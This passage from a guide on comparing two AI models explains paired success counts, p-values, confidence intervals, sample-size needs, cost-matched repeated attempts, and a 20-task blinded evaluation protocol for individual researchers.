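The new model won 30 of the 42 disagreements, which gives a mid-p value of 0.005. If resampling whole projects shows that the 120 tasks provide only as much information as about 91 independent tasks, the overall interval widens to between 3 and 26 points. That is still entirely above zero, so the result supports claim 1 for this group's mix of work, but it doesn't establish that the gain is as large as 10 points.

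The result for literature questions is inconclusive, because the new model could be anywhere from 12 points worse to 20 points better. To detect a 10-point gain when exactly one of the two models succeeds on a third of the tasks, the group needs about 260 literature questions, and it has 48. It also can't conclude that the new model helps more with derivations than with literature, because the difference between those two gains is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

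The group then tests claim 3 on the data analyses, where it has written checks such as whether the code reproduces known totals. The new model costs $0.60 per attempt and the old one $0.10, so the old model gets six attempts and submits the first that passes the checks. With six attempts, the old model solves 25 of the 42 tasks instead of 19, while the new model solves 27 with one. The new model alone succeeds on seven tasks and the old one alone on five. The gain is 5 percentage points, with an interval from −11 to +21, so the group still doesn't know whether the new model is better at equal cost.

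It could reasonably start using the new model for derivations, try repeated attempts with the old model for data analysis, and wait for more evidence before paying more for literature searches.

### A version with 20 tasks

One researcher can run a smaller version of the test with a few days of work. The researcher draws 20 requests at random from their own log, preferably from 20 different pieces of work, and writes the rubrics before running both models once on each task with the same tools. A short script hides the models' names and shuffles the answers. Waiting a week before grading helps the researcher forget which model wrote which answer. Having a colleague grade even five of the tasks can show whether the rubrics are clear.

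*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through a paired result of this size. Both methods succeed on seven tasks, only the new method on eight, only the old method on one, and neither on four. The exact p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ = 0.039, and the mid-p value is 0.021. The gain is 35 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 57, so the researcher would know the new method was better but not by how much.

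Most real differences are too small to detect with 20 tasks. If the new model succeeds where the old one fails on 25% of tasks, and the reverse happens on 10%, the result will be significant only about one time in six. For a good chance of detecting a difference, those figures would have to be about 50% and 5%. If the new model wins four tasks that the old one fails and loses two the other way, that is not evidence that the models are equally good.

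The usual formula for error bars is also unreliable for a test this small. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it can produce intervals that extend above 100% or shrink to zero width. A model that solves all 20 tasks gets a standard error of zero, which implies that it could never fail. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, puts the model's true success rate between 84% and 100%.

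Twenty tasks are enough to find a very large difference, to refute a claim that the new model never makes a certain kind of mistake, or to show that it costs ten times as much on ordinary requests. They also give a rough first estimate of how often the models disagree. Seven disagreements in 20, for example, are compatible with a true rate from 18% to 57%. If six researchers in different areas each run the same 20-task protocol and agree beforehand to pool their results, they will have the 120 tasks the full version needs.
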